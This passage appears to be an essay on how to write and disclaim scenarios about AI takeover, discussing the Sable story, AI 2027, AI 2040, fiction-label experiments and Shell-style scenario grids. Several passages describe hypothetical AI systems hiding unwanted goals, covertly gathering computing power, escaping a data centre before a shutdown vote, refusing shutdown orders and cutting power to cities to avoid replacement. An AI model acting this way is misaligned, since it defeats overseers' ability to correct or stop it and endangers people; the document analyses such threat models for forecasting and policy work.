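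The second phrase alone could mean that most futures are fine. Two paragraphs later they rule out that reading with a disjunctive argument that many paths lead to the same ending, and they also acknowledge the conjunction problem. So they don't claim that the plot will happen, but they still predict its ending, as the book's title commits them to doing.

Another page, *Why did you pick this setup?*, explains some of the story's details. Yudkowsky and Soares set the story as early as they could because the near future is easier to write about, but they say they are uncertain whether events will move that soon. They give three other ways it could begin. A breakthrough in learning or memory could produce far more general AI systems. Language models could stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI could spread gradually through the economy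 until systems acting together could cut humanity out. They add that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the details of the story.

*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* also presents a step in the middle of the plot as only one possibility. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the start of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9. The story uses a slower version because readers could follow it more easily.

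This is far more useful than the usual disclaimer because readers learn which details are arbitrary and what could replace them. But readers who never visit the website will miss most of it. The supplement opens modestly but also makes the bolder claim that almost all paths end in the same place. The three alternative openings don't establish this, since two of them stop after AI has become more capable but before anything has gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but say they didn't have the time or space to write them.

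*If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a 40-minute video from AI in Context, the video series of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has since retold the story with some of the steps replaced. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes. In the book, Sable does most of its reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read, and works as a single mind across 200,000 processors. In the video, it reasons in text, as current language models do, and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context wanted to show that a dangerous scenario may not need any major change in how AI systems work. A reader who thought Sable's private language was the weak point of the story can now see a version without it, although the storytellers still decide how it ends.

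A disclaimer doesn't answer the objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the EA Forum. The essay complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence, and that one of their book's three parts is entirely about Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the Sable story was never meant as proof, but their case then depends on Part I, where the essay says there is too little evidence.

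*How AI Takeover May Happen In 2 Years*, a story from the forum LessWrong, puts its disclaimer in the opening paragraphs, before the plot begins. The writer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and does not expect AI to develop so fast or to be so hard to control. Readers learn in which direction the writer thinks the story is wrong, which they couldn't learn from "not a prediction" alone, but they don't learn what would happen instead. A takeover should be less likely if AI is easier to control than in the story, but readers can't tell from the disclaimer how much less likely.

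### Experiments on fact and fiction labels

Psychologists have used stories unrelated to AI to test whether labels change what readers believe. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave students "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They told some students it was a newspaper report and others it was a short story from a fiction magazine. The students then answered questions about related issues, such as whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

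In three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, the label made no significant difference to these beliefs. One group in the third experiment read that the story was a doctor's dream, and their answers were much like everyone else's.

One possible reason is that many students didn't take in the label. In each experiment, about a third of them could not correctly say afterward whether the story was true, although the label was in bold at the top of the story and, in two of the experiments, on every page. Some may have given their own opinion instead of what the label said. Among the students who got the label right, there were a few differences, but they conflict. In the first experiment, those who thought they had read fiction judged stabbings to be more common than the newspaper readers did. In the second, the newspaper readers were more persuaded and wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric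 patients.

Green and Brock addressed the forgetting in a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a gentler story about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. Before reading, each student had to circle whether the story was fact or fiction, and afterward only 11 of 165 got it wrong. The label still had no effect, but the story moved readers' beliefs about loyalty and friendship to an average of 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50 among students who had not read it.

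How absorbed readers were in the story, which Green and Brock call transportation, did matter. In the fourth experiment, students told to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grade reader became less absorbed than the others and ended with beliefs further from the story's (4.65 compared with 4.86). In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked students to circle anything in the murder story that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half more than ten. In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance to persuasion among the possible effects of absorption. Making a scenario gripping may therefore weaken the effect of the disclaimer at the top.

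Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, tested a much harsher label, "fake", meaning that a story is untrue and meant to deceive. To check that readers understand such labels, they first asked 135 students to rate the trustworthiness of different kinds of stories on a five-point scale. News stories averaged 4.15, fiction 2.71, and fake stories 1.70. In the main experiment, 186 adults from a British online panel read either a shortened "Murder at the Mall" or an unrelated story, then rated how dangerous psychiatric patients are, with higher numbers meaning more dangerous.

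| What people read | Average belief (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| An unrelated story | 3.90 |
| The murder story, introduced as a lie its author had admitted to | 4.46 |
| The murder story, introduced as a news article | 4.79 |
| The murder story, introduced as fiction | 4.94 |

Compared with the control group, even people who knew the story was a lie thought psychiatric patients were more dangerous. Introducing the story as a lie roughly halved the effect it had as fiction. The difference between the lie and news versions was not statistically reliable overall and appeared only among readers who enjoy effortful thinking. The fiction and news versions again had equally strong effects.

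The evidence is mixed. *Amazing but true* (2014) found signs that readers rely more on stories presented as factual when they update their picture of reality. In *Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006), Green, Garst and colleagues had 392 students read a speech presented as either a real event or a dramatic creation. The "fact" label seemed to make students examine the speech more critically, but the speech was equally persuasive under both labels. If the same is true of scenarios, calling one fiction may make readers check it less carefully, the opposite of what the writer wants.

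### Warnings and corrections

A warning goes further than a label, because it tells readers to expect mistakes. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, gave students stories containing false statements about the world and later tested their general knowledge. Students who were told beforehand that authors take liberties with facts gave fewer wrong answers from the stories, but they also gave fewer wrong answers to questions unrelated to the stories. The warning had made them more cautious in general, not less reliant on the stories. Making the stories easier to read, so that students had more attention to spare for spotting errors, didn't help either.

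Students repeated fewer errors when they had to check for one after every sentence. But they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the work for the blog *OnFiction*.

Correcting a story afterward has similar limits. In *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception* (2011), Green and Donahue gave some of their 160 participants a story presented as fiction and others the same story presented as fact. They later told some of the second group that the story was inaccurate, either because of an accidental error or because its author had lied. In every condition, readers' attitudes differed from those of people who had read no story. In its summary of the study, the Institute for PR suggests this may be because people automatically believe what they read, and may be willing but unable to make the effort to reject it afterward.

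### Applying the results to stories about the future

None of these experiments measured how likely readers thought a future event was. The closest measure comes from Green and Brock's murder story, after which students estimated how often fatal stabbings happen. For stabbings at an Ohio mall, the options ran from once every 50 years to once a week. The label made little difference to the estimates, but the three experiments that used this story had no control group that read nothing, so they can't show whether the story raised the estimates.

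The labels also served a different purpose from a disclaimer on a scenario. Readers of a murder story labeled "fiction" learn that the murder never happened. Someone reading a story set in 2031 already knows that its events haven't happened and needs information about how likely those events are, which nobody in these experiments received.

Readers are sometimes right to let fiction influence them. An invented murder may draw attention to a real weakness in how hospitals supervise patients, and an invented takeover may reveal a route that readers had never considered. It is good if the disclaimer leaves such lessons intact. The false facts in Marsh and Fazio's stories are different, because anyone who repeats one is wrong. The dates and company names in an AI story seem closer to those facts than to an attitude about psychiatric patients. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to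 suspect that some readers will remember the dates and names as forecasts despite a disclaimer.

The lack of a difference between stories labeled fact and stories labeled fiction also calls for some caution, because Appel and Malečkar had between 36 and 40 readers for each version of the murder story. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only fairly large differences (about 0.6 standard deviations), so a label could have a smaller effect that the study did not detect.

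Marsh and Fazio's warning made people more cautious in general, which is probably the most worrying result for a scenario writer. If a vague disclaimer works in the same way, readers will lower their estimates for the outcome as well as for the plot. This is a guess from an experiment on trivia, but it favours a disclaimer that is specific about what to doubt.

### Rewriting a weak disclaimer

A typical weak disclaimer for the Norvane story might read:

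> This story is one of many possible futures. It is not a prediction.

A stronger version names a step that could go otherwise and gives the alternative:

> We do not expect events to follow this story. In Chapter 3 the system escapes from Norvane through a security flaw. Norvane might well fix that flaw in time, but it could then release the system itself, for profit, and we think people would be about as likely to lose control of it. We chose 2031 because a near date is easier to write about, and we have no special reason to favour that year. If you think people could always take back control, you disagree with our warning as well as our story.

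The writer has to believe each of these sentences. If a deliberate release would be safer than an escape, perhaps because the company would be watching the system closely, the writer should admit that the alternative makes the outcome less likely. The writer should also choose a step that readers are likely to doubt. Norvane could have had another name, for example, but saying so won't change anyone's mind.

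Most of this advice is inference. None of the experiments described above tested a disclaimer that names a replaceable step, offers an alternative or explains the choice of a date. The best indirect support is that Marsh and Fazio's students made fewer errors when they checked each sentence, which suggests that doubts about specific claims help more than general doubts. But those students did the checking themselves, whereas here the writer does it for readers.

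The evidence on how to get a disclaimer noticed is slightly better. When Green and Brock printed the label in bold type on every page, about a third of their students still answered wrongly about it. Nearly all of those who had to circle an answer before reading got it right later. A website could similarly ask readers to tick which parts of the story the writer expects to be wrong. This should help them remember the disclaimer, though remembering the label did not change what the students believed.

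A writer can also put the alternative into the story at the point where it matters. In Chapter 3, a Norvane manager might mention that the board was going to vote on releasing the system the following month anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares tried something similar by showing that Sable had several options at each stage. This reminds even readers who skipped the note that the story is only one possibility. But it might also make the story more absorbing, and so make readers less inclined to question the plot. We can't tell from any experiment described here which effect would be larger.

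## Giving one story several endings

A branching story shows readers at least two ways the plot could go. If a manager in a story with one ending mentions a coming vote, readers learn that the plot could have gone differently, but they see only one outcome.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known branching story about AI. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues say they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. The second ending covers some of the others, though fewer than a reader might suppose.

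### How *AI 2027* divides

The shared opening runs to October 2027. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that become good at programming and so speed up AI research. China steals OpenBrain's leading model early in 2027 and is then only a few months behind. The systems improve themselves faster and faster, and they develop goals of their own. Staff notice warning signs, including what looks like sabotage of safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about them to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to carry on or slow down.

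In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI systems design successors that share their goals, and officials and companies come to rely on them for nearly everything. The United States and China make a deal to end their rivalry, without knowing that the AI systems on both sides are working against them. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to check the result and can't be sure that the new method works, but it does. The United States then makes a similar deal with China, but this time the American systems are on the humans' side.

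Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the first one they finished became "race". They added the other branch afterward, from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. They drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis.

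The writers reached the first ending by asking what would happen next, and the second by asking what success would look like. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, that the group wanted to show which decisions separated the two outcomes. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that they considered the race ending more likely. A reader choosing between two links on a web page may assume that the endings are equally likely.

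### The arithmetic of a shared opening

Suppose a story has six shared steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, and then divides into two equally likely endings. (These numbers are invented.) The shared steps have a combined probability of 0.8^6, or about 26%, so each ending has a probability of about 13%. The other 74% is the residual category, the probability that events depart from the story before it divides and so fall outside the published scenarios.

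No number of endings can reduce the residual category below 74%, because every ending depends on the same six steps. Only a shorter or more probable opening would lower that limit. The table shows what happens if the writer keeps the 80% steps and the two equal endings but divides the story at a different point.

| The story divides after | Probability of the opening | Each ending | Futures outside the story |
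|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 64% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 steps | 41% | 20% | 59% |
| 6 steps | 26% | 13% | 74% |
| 8 steps | 17% | 8% | 83% |

Even these figures are high, because each ending is only a broad description, such as "the committee votes to slow down". If each ending instead adds four more steps after the sixth, each 80% likely, its probability falls from 13% to about 5%. The two detailed endings then have a combined probability of 11%, the same as the original ten-step story.

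The residual category also limits what readers can learn about the outcome. Suppose one of the two endings is a catastrophe with a probability of 13%. The total probability of catastrophe is then 13% if none of the futures outside the story end in catastrophe, 28% if a fifth of them do, and 87% if all of them do. The branching story is consistent with each of these figures. It shows how the outcome might depend on one choice if everything before that choice goes as described.

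Pairing a good ending with a bad one also does not make a disjunctive argument, because only the bad ending leads to catastrophe. Both endings follow from the same opening, so a sceptic who rejects its third step rejects both.

The doubtful step in *AI 2027* is its pace. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, events move more slowly in about four out of five futures, but both endings share the opening's fast pace. Lifland says that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few such changes even as some of its forecasts changed. A long opening is hard to revise because every branch depends on it.

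### Likely details and missing surprises

Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The writers tried to choose the answers they thought most likely on broad questions, such as whether the systems would turn against people and how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in many details they knew were improbable.

Lifland's example is the AI systems' goals. The team listed possible goals and put the most likely one into the story, in which the systems come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland recalled, though he wasn't certain of the figure, that the team gave this possibility perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If so, this detail alone means the whole story can be at most 20% likely, even before considering the dates or the theft. The choice was still reasonable,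 because any other specific goal would have been less likely, and leaving the goals unspecified would have given critics less to examine.

Choosing the most likely event at every point creates a different problem. Lifland imagines that some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every time. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in three years is 67%. The version with no extraordinary events, at 33%, is still the best single guess, since a version with exactly one, in a month the writer has to name, has a chance of only about 1%. That best guess will be wrong two times out of three, always because it leaves out extraordinary events.

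MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary that gives only its writer's own views, admires the scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth". A superpower might start a war, the American president might put enormous tariffs on computer chips, or the head of an important company might turn out to be a criminal. Adding a few such events would make the story more like real history but less likely to come true, since those particular events probably won't happen. The commentary adds that surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. War or strict regulation could delay it by years, while a breakthrough in hardware would save less time. If that is right, a story without surprises will usually show AI advancing too quickly.

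A second ending doesn't fix this. The writers foresaw that the committee's vote could go either way, and the story runs smoothly before the vote and in both branches after it. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though he notes that each one would have given critics something to call absurd. A writer could draw one or two unlikely events at random from a list and tell readers, who would then know that these events stand for surprises in general and aren't predictions.

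### Choosing the branch

Writers often have a story branch at a human decision, because a decision makes a good scene and shows readers what someone could do. A story can also branch on an unknown fact, such as whether a certain method of controlling AI will work, which shows readers what needs to be found out.

The endings of *AI 2027* differ in whether the committee decides to slow down and in whether the new safety methods work. In the ending where it slows down, the methods work, but they could have failed. The table uses invented figures for a story with this structure. The committee is equally likely to vote either way, and the methods work in 30% of cases if it slows down and in 10% if it doesn't. The percentages are shares of the futures in which the story's opening has already happened.

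| | The methods work | The methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| **The committee slows down** | 15% (slowdown ending) | 35% (no ending) |
| **The committee carries on** | 5% (no ending) | 45% (race ending) |

The two endings cover only 60% of these futures. With these numbers, slowing down triples the chance of success, but 70% of the futures in which the committee slows down still end badly. A reader who sees only the two published endings will think that the committee's vote alone decides the outcome.

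The *AI 2027* team knew about this gap. Lifland says they spent some time on a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if making the systems safe took longer than two or three months. They gave up because they couldn't find realistic political events that would allow enough time. He considers the attempt valuable, and it may be the best argument for writing a second ending, because it showed the team that they had no believable story in which people got the time they might need. Readers of the finished scenario don't see that failure, though they would learn more about the danger from it than from the successful ending.

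Placing a branch at a human decision also assumes that the decision can still affect the outcome. The MIRI commentator doubts this, and argues that by 2027 OpenBrain's most advanced system would have read *AI 2027*, would know that a committee might vote to shut it down, and would prepare by escaping from its data centre first. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the system had no reason to do anything so dramatic. They and the commentator disagree about how much risk such a system would take before it was strong enough to be sure of winning. If the commentator is right, the two branches converge soon after the vote. Before choosing a branch point, a writer should check that each option would change what follows.

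An early branch leaves fewer futures outside the story, as the first table shows, but it takes more work to write and makes the endings harder to compare. If two branches separate in 2026 and end in 2030, they will differ in dozens of ways, and readers can't tell which difference mattered. A late branch works more like an experiment in which only one thing changes. *AI 2027* branches late, which suits its aim of showing what depends on a particular decision, but this means readers must first accept a long opening.

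Another ending helps most when it covers the most likely outcome that the existing endings leave out. In the invented example, this is a third ending in which the committee slows down and the methods fail anyway. Adding it would raise the coverage from 60% to 95% and correct the impression that caution is always enough. But a reader can hardly keep ten endings in mind, and past some number a table of possibilities will work better than more chapters.

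Writers also have to decide which ending to write first. If they start with the likelier one, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did, they can work out its plot without steering it towards a contrast with the other. Reading order may also matter, but none of the experiments described earlier tested it. Writers can add a sentence where the story branches to say which ending they think more likely and whether they wrote the other to show what success would take.

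The tabletop exercises could have supplied better evidence about the branches. The MIRI commentator asked how often the players reached each kind of outcome and urged Kokotajlo to compile the figures from his notes. Twenty-five games would give only a rough idea, since the players bring their own assumptions and the organisers write the rules. But if most games had ended in a third way, that would have been a good reason to write a third ending.

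### Whether a good and a bad ending read as a moral

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They reject the easy reading of its two endings as a fable in which the committee that slows down saves humanity and the committee that hurries destroys it.

Some of what they have said elsewhere supports them, because it makes the slowdown ending look like a poor way to promote slowing down. In that ending, people keep control of AI, but a small group of technology executives and American officials controls nearly everything, an arrangement Alexander calls "technofeudalism". His co-authors later summed up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra*, an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, called both endings bleak.

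Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, doubts the remedy too. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and published for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that a few months would probably not be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. Readers who concluded from *AI 2027* that a short delay would be enough have drawn a lesson he thinks is probably false.

But the story's form still encourages readers to draw the moral. One vote separates survival from extinction, and the writers describe the slowdown branch as the more hopeful one. They wrote that ending because they wanted a hopeful one, so it is hard to see how predictive accuracy alone could explain it. The MIRI commentator finds only the race ending realistic, says the other depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", and calls it an exercise in hope. The commentator doesn't object to such exercises as long as writers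 label them.

The authors' answer therefore fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending, which is a conditional forecast. It describes how things might go if they go well. A general statement that neither ending is a recommendation doesn't tell readers this. A writer could do so at the branch, for example:

> We think the committee would probably carry on. If it did slow down, we think the new methods would probably fail. We wrote the version in which they work to see what else would have to go right.

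Some people worry that scenarios like *AI 2027* will make a race seem inevitable and so help to bring one about. The MIRI commentator agrees that nobody should treat racing as unavoidable, but thinks forecasters should still give the prediction they believe. A second ending helps a little because it shows officials choosing an alternative to racing.

### *AI 2040*: a recommendation with four alternatives

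In July 2026 the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which has a different purpose. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They make AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and put off superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, AI systems would have taken over AI research completely in 2030.

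The authors call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend that governments adopt the plan, though they don't expect them to. But they say that what happens after adoption is a prediction. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the same division in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The American government makes only good choices because the writers decided it would, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them. This let the team include the long slowdown that it couldn't write realistically for *AI 2027*.

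The conjunction problem matters little if it only makes the plan unlikely to be adopted, since people often ignore good advice. But it weakens the case for the plan if the promised effects depend on a long chain of events after adoption. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even then. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that something like the plan is adopted and catastrophe is avoided. That would be low for a forecast, but the 15% matters more for a recommendation because readers can compare it with the risk under other policies. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

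The boundary between the two parts isn't always clear. By the mid-2030s most Americans in the story have lost their jobs, and the government pays everyone a generous dividend from AI-driven growth. Alexander admits that readers may wonder where the political will for such policies comes from. The writers answer that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians choose well. A critic can fairly ask whether the dividend is a predicted effect of the agreement or one more good choice that the writers assume America will make.

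A scenario labelled as a recommendation can still be judged as a forecast. *AI 2040*, an article on the small German site F-NEWS, repeats the statement that the scenario describes what should happen, but then finds it unconvincing as a forecast because too many conditions must hold at once. That objection deserves an answer if it is about whether the plan would work, but not if it is about whether governments will adopt the plan, which the scenario doesn't try to predict.

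Plan A is also one of several paths. The authors contrast it with four alternatives, B, C, D and S, which they say correspond to the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence or fail to. Plan S, for instance, is meant to halt all progress at the frontier of AI for at least a few years. Qubit's headline referred to five possible scenarios. There are five paths, but the headline suggests five forecasts of equal standing, whereas the authors recommend one path and use the others mainly for comparison.

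Five paths still don't cover every possibility. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader pointed out that none of them has the American government taking over the AI companies, even though the law might allow it and voters who dislike the companies might welcome it. In a forecast, leaving out a possible future might make the probabilities wrong. The omission matters more here because the paths support a recommendation, and a policy hasn't been shown to be the best if a possible alternative was left out.

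Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants other people to fill such gaps. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) complains that nobody has publicly worked through rival proposals in nearly as much depth. He would like to see many competing scenarios, some of them predictions and others recommendations, with Plan S among the candidates. He also suggests versions of Plan A that change one important element, such as restricting the supply of computing power instead of research on algorithms. Readers could then compare two futures and know which decision had made the difference, which is the main advantage of a late branch.

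## Building a set of separate scenarios

Each story in a scenario set has its own opening, so a reader who finds one of them absurd still has to deal with the others. In a branching story, a reader can dismiss every ending by rejecting the shared opening. Separate stories take more work to write, and the writer has a harder time choosing which futures to cover, because nobody can write up all of them. Corporate planners have faced that choice since the late 1960s, and writers on AI have borrowed much of their method.

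### How Shell learned to use scenarios

Herman Kahn, an American strategist best known for his work on nuclear war, popularised scenarios as a way of thinking about the long-term future. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes the trials that followed, and its account of the failures is the most useful part.

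Shell planned from forecasts at the time. Wack complained that managers come to rely on forecasts because they are often reasonably accurate, as the world often stays much the same. But forecasts fail when something large changes, which is when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that American output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

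The French trial used a two-by-two grid. The planners didn't know how much natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be available, or whether France would liberalise an oil market that favoured national companies. Two possibilities for each question gave four scenarios. Describing all four in as much detail as a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and the combinations led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies, with nothing to help a manager choose between them. The two-by-two grid has since become the best-known way to build a set of scenarios, although one of the scenario method's founders found it inadequate by itself.

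When the planners studied how the uncertainties affected one another, they did learn that some things they had thought uncertain were already settled. Wack calls these predetermined elements, meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people downstream can expect the effects at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later.

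Shell's central planners then wrote four global scenarios. One was "surprise-free" and continued existing trends. In another, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take. In a third, economic growth halved, and in the last, coal and nuclear power displaced some oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but top managers could not act on them.

Wack rejects the explanation that managers can't cope with uncertainty, since the same people regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. For drilling, they had geological theories, comparable sites and ways to spread the risk, but the scenarios gave them only the uncertainty. So the planners studied what each oil-producing country, group of consumers and company wanted. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, and concluded that Iran would stop expanding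 production and try to raise prices instead. Managers could use this analysis because it identified who would act, why and roughly when.

Wack thought that a good scenario improves its readers' decisions by changing their assumptions about how the world works. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise says that scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (MIT Sloan Management Review) describes a later version, the Oxford approach, in which people use possible futures to rethink their understanding of the present.

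The evidence that this works is weaker than the method's reputation suggests. Shell (2013) says its decision makers were "mentally prepared" for the oil crisis of 1973 because they had already imagined it. According to the introduction to Wack's article, they were ready for the event, if not for its timing, and Shell sold its excess oil before prices collapsed in the early 1980s, while competitors had stockpiled theirs. But these accounts come from the company and its former head of scenarios, and nobody can say what Shell would have done without the scenarios. According to strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) also finds that many organisations fail to carry the lessons into their strategy.

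### The steps, with an example about losing control of AI

In *Scenario Planning*, a 1995 guide for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, Paul Schoemaker has planners identify the main trends and uncertainties, then build several scenarios from them. The example below, which is entirely invented, follows this basic order and adds some checks.

The writer first chooses a specific question. "What is the future of AI?" is too broad, because it gives the writer no reason to leave anything out. In the example, a parliamentary committee has to decide whether to require power companies, hospitals and banks to stay able to operate without AI. The committee wants to know how humans could permanently lose control to AI systems by 2050, the same outcome as in the Norvane story.

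Next the writer separates what is settled from what is uncertain. One settled fact is that nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. The uncertainties include how fast AI will improve, whether tests can reveal a system's hidden goals, whether one developer will be far ahead, and how far governments will cooperate. The common mistake at this stage is to treat an idea as impossible because it sounds absurd. Schoemaker writes that when Billy Mitchell proposed that aircraft could sink battleships, the American secretary of war offered to stand on the bridge of one while Mitchell tried. In a 1921 test, Mitchell's bombers sank a captured German battleship.

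The writer then chooses two uncertain variables that strongly affect the outcome. They should be as independent of each other as possible, because if one largely determined the other, some cells of the grid would describe very unlikely futures. They should also be outside the reader's control. "Whether hospitals can work without AI" would be a poor choice because the committee is deciding that. The example uses the reliability of tests for hidden goals and the size of the leading developer's lead.

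| | One developer is far ahead | Many developers are level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests reveal hidden goals** | Caught in Testing | The Handover |
| **Tests miss hidden goals** | The Trusted System | Rival Machines |

Each cell then gets a story:

> *Caught in Testing.* By 2033 Norvane's systems are two years ahead of anyone else's. Before releasing a new system, Norvane's engineers discover that it has learned to gather computing power it doesn't need and to hide this from them. They spend fourteen months retraining it. Norvane can delay the release because its customers have no comparable system to switch to. In 2050 people can still switch the systems off, though they depend on one company to do it.

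> *The Handover.* Eight companies sell equally good AI systems that follow instructions. A bank that lets its system approve loans overnight takes customers from banks that wait for a human signature. Power companies and ministries make similar choices, one at a time. By 2046 nobody knows how to run these services without the systems. Voters elect a government that promises to take the decisions back, but it gives up after eleven days of blackouts, and no later government succeeds.

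> *The Trusted System.* Norvane's system passes every test, and by 2036 most governments and large companies use copies of it. Training has accidentally given it goals nobody wanted. Officials who doubt its reports have no equally capable system to check them against. In 2039 it stops obeying orders to shut down. By then it controls the factories, networks and weapons that people would need to resist it.

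> *Rival Machines.* Several developers' systems have different hidden goals. In 2035 one system cuts the power to three cities to stop engineers from replacing it. Another company's system, which gains nothing from the attack, helps the engineers trace it. Thousands of people die, and governments close half the industry for four years, but people regain control.

Humans lose control in *The Handover* and *The Trusted System*, and keep or regain it in the other two. Neither variable determines the outcome alone. Reliable tests help when the leading developer has time to act on them, but they don't stop competitors from handing over too much to systems that work perfectly. The grid sets only the conditions, and the endings are the writer's judgment. In *Rival Machines*, for example, the systems might have made a deal with each other. Two bad endings out of four therefore don't imply a 50% chance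 of losing control.

The committee can now test its rule against each story, which is how planners want readers to use a set of scenarios. The rule would matter most in *The Handover*, since it would preserve the skills that people lose there. It would save lives during the blackouts in *Rival Machines*. It would probably do little in *The Trusted System*, and in *Caught in Testing* people keep control without it.

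Before publishing, the writer should check whether the dates are possible, whether the conditions of each cell last as long as the plot needs, and whether any powerful group accepts a position it would hate and could change. *The Trusted System* has this last problem, because rival governments would be reluctant to rely on one foreign company's system. The story needs to explain why they do. Perhaps those that refuse fall behind militarily.

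The last step is to name early signs that events are moving towards one story rather than another. A useful sign differs between the stories, so "AI becomes more capable" doesn't help, because it happens in all four. To measure how reliable tests are, researchers could plant hidden goals in some systems and count how many the testers find. They could measure the leader's advantage by counting the months before a fifth developer matches its best system.

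### Four sets about AI

Several organisations have already built sets of scenarios about AI. The British Government Office for Science wrote five for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, set them out in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), and updated the set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built five scenarios in *The future of AI*, which reflects events up to April 2025. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has published a pair of scenarios as *AI Pathways*.

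| Set | Variables | Stories | Intended readers | Does it include catastrophe? | Does it give probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation | 5 | Government departments and experts on AI policy | It includes serious harm from misuse and accidents | No |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Six: much the same five, plus job losses | 5 | Policymakers in every department | As a possibility, but not as an event in any story | No, these were outside the project's scope |
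| Centre for Future Generations | Two main ones: speed of progress and concentration of control | 5, with 10 endings | Policymakers | Yes, in endings such as "Loss of Control" | No, the team considered them and decided against |
| Foresight Institute | None in common | 2 | People working on AI strategy | No | Not for the stories, but it set up forecasting questions on milestones |

The British team began with a larger grid than Shell's. Two extremes for each of five variables gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, the team kept most of the variables but separated job losses from how widely people use AI, because these are different questions.

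The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped some because they were mainly causes or effects of others. Job losses, for instance, depend largely on how much AI systems can do unaided. The nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives.

The published version has five scenarios, but its two main variables have two values each and so give only four combinations. At least two scenarios must share a combination and differ in some other way. Each scenario is also a branching story. In "Plateau", where AI progress stalls, the ending depends on whether one company's enormous final training run succeeds. If it brings only modest gains, AI becomes a useful, ordinary tool. If it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download,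 and hackers use versions without safeguards to attack businesses and city governments.

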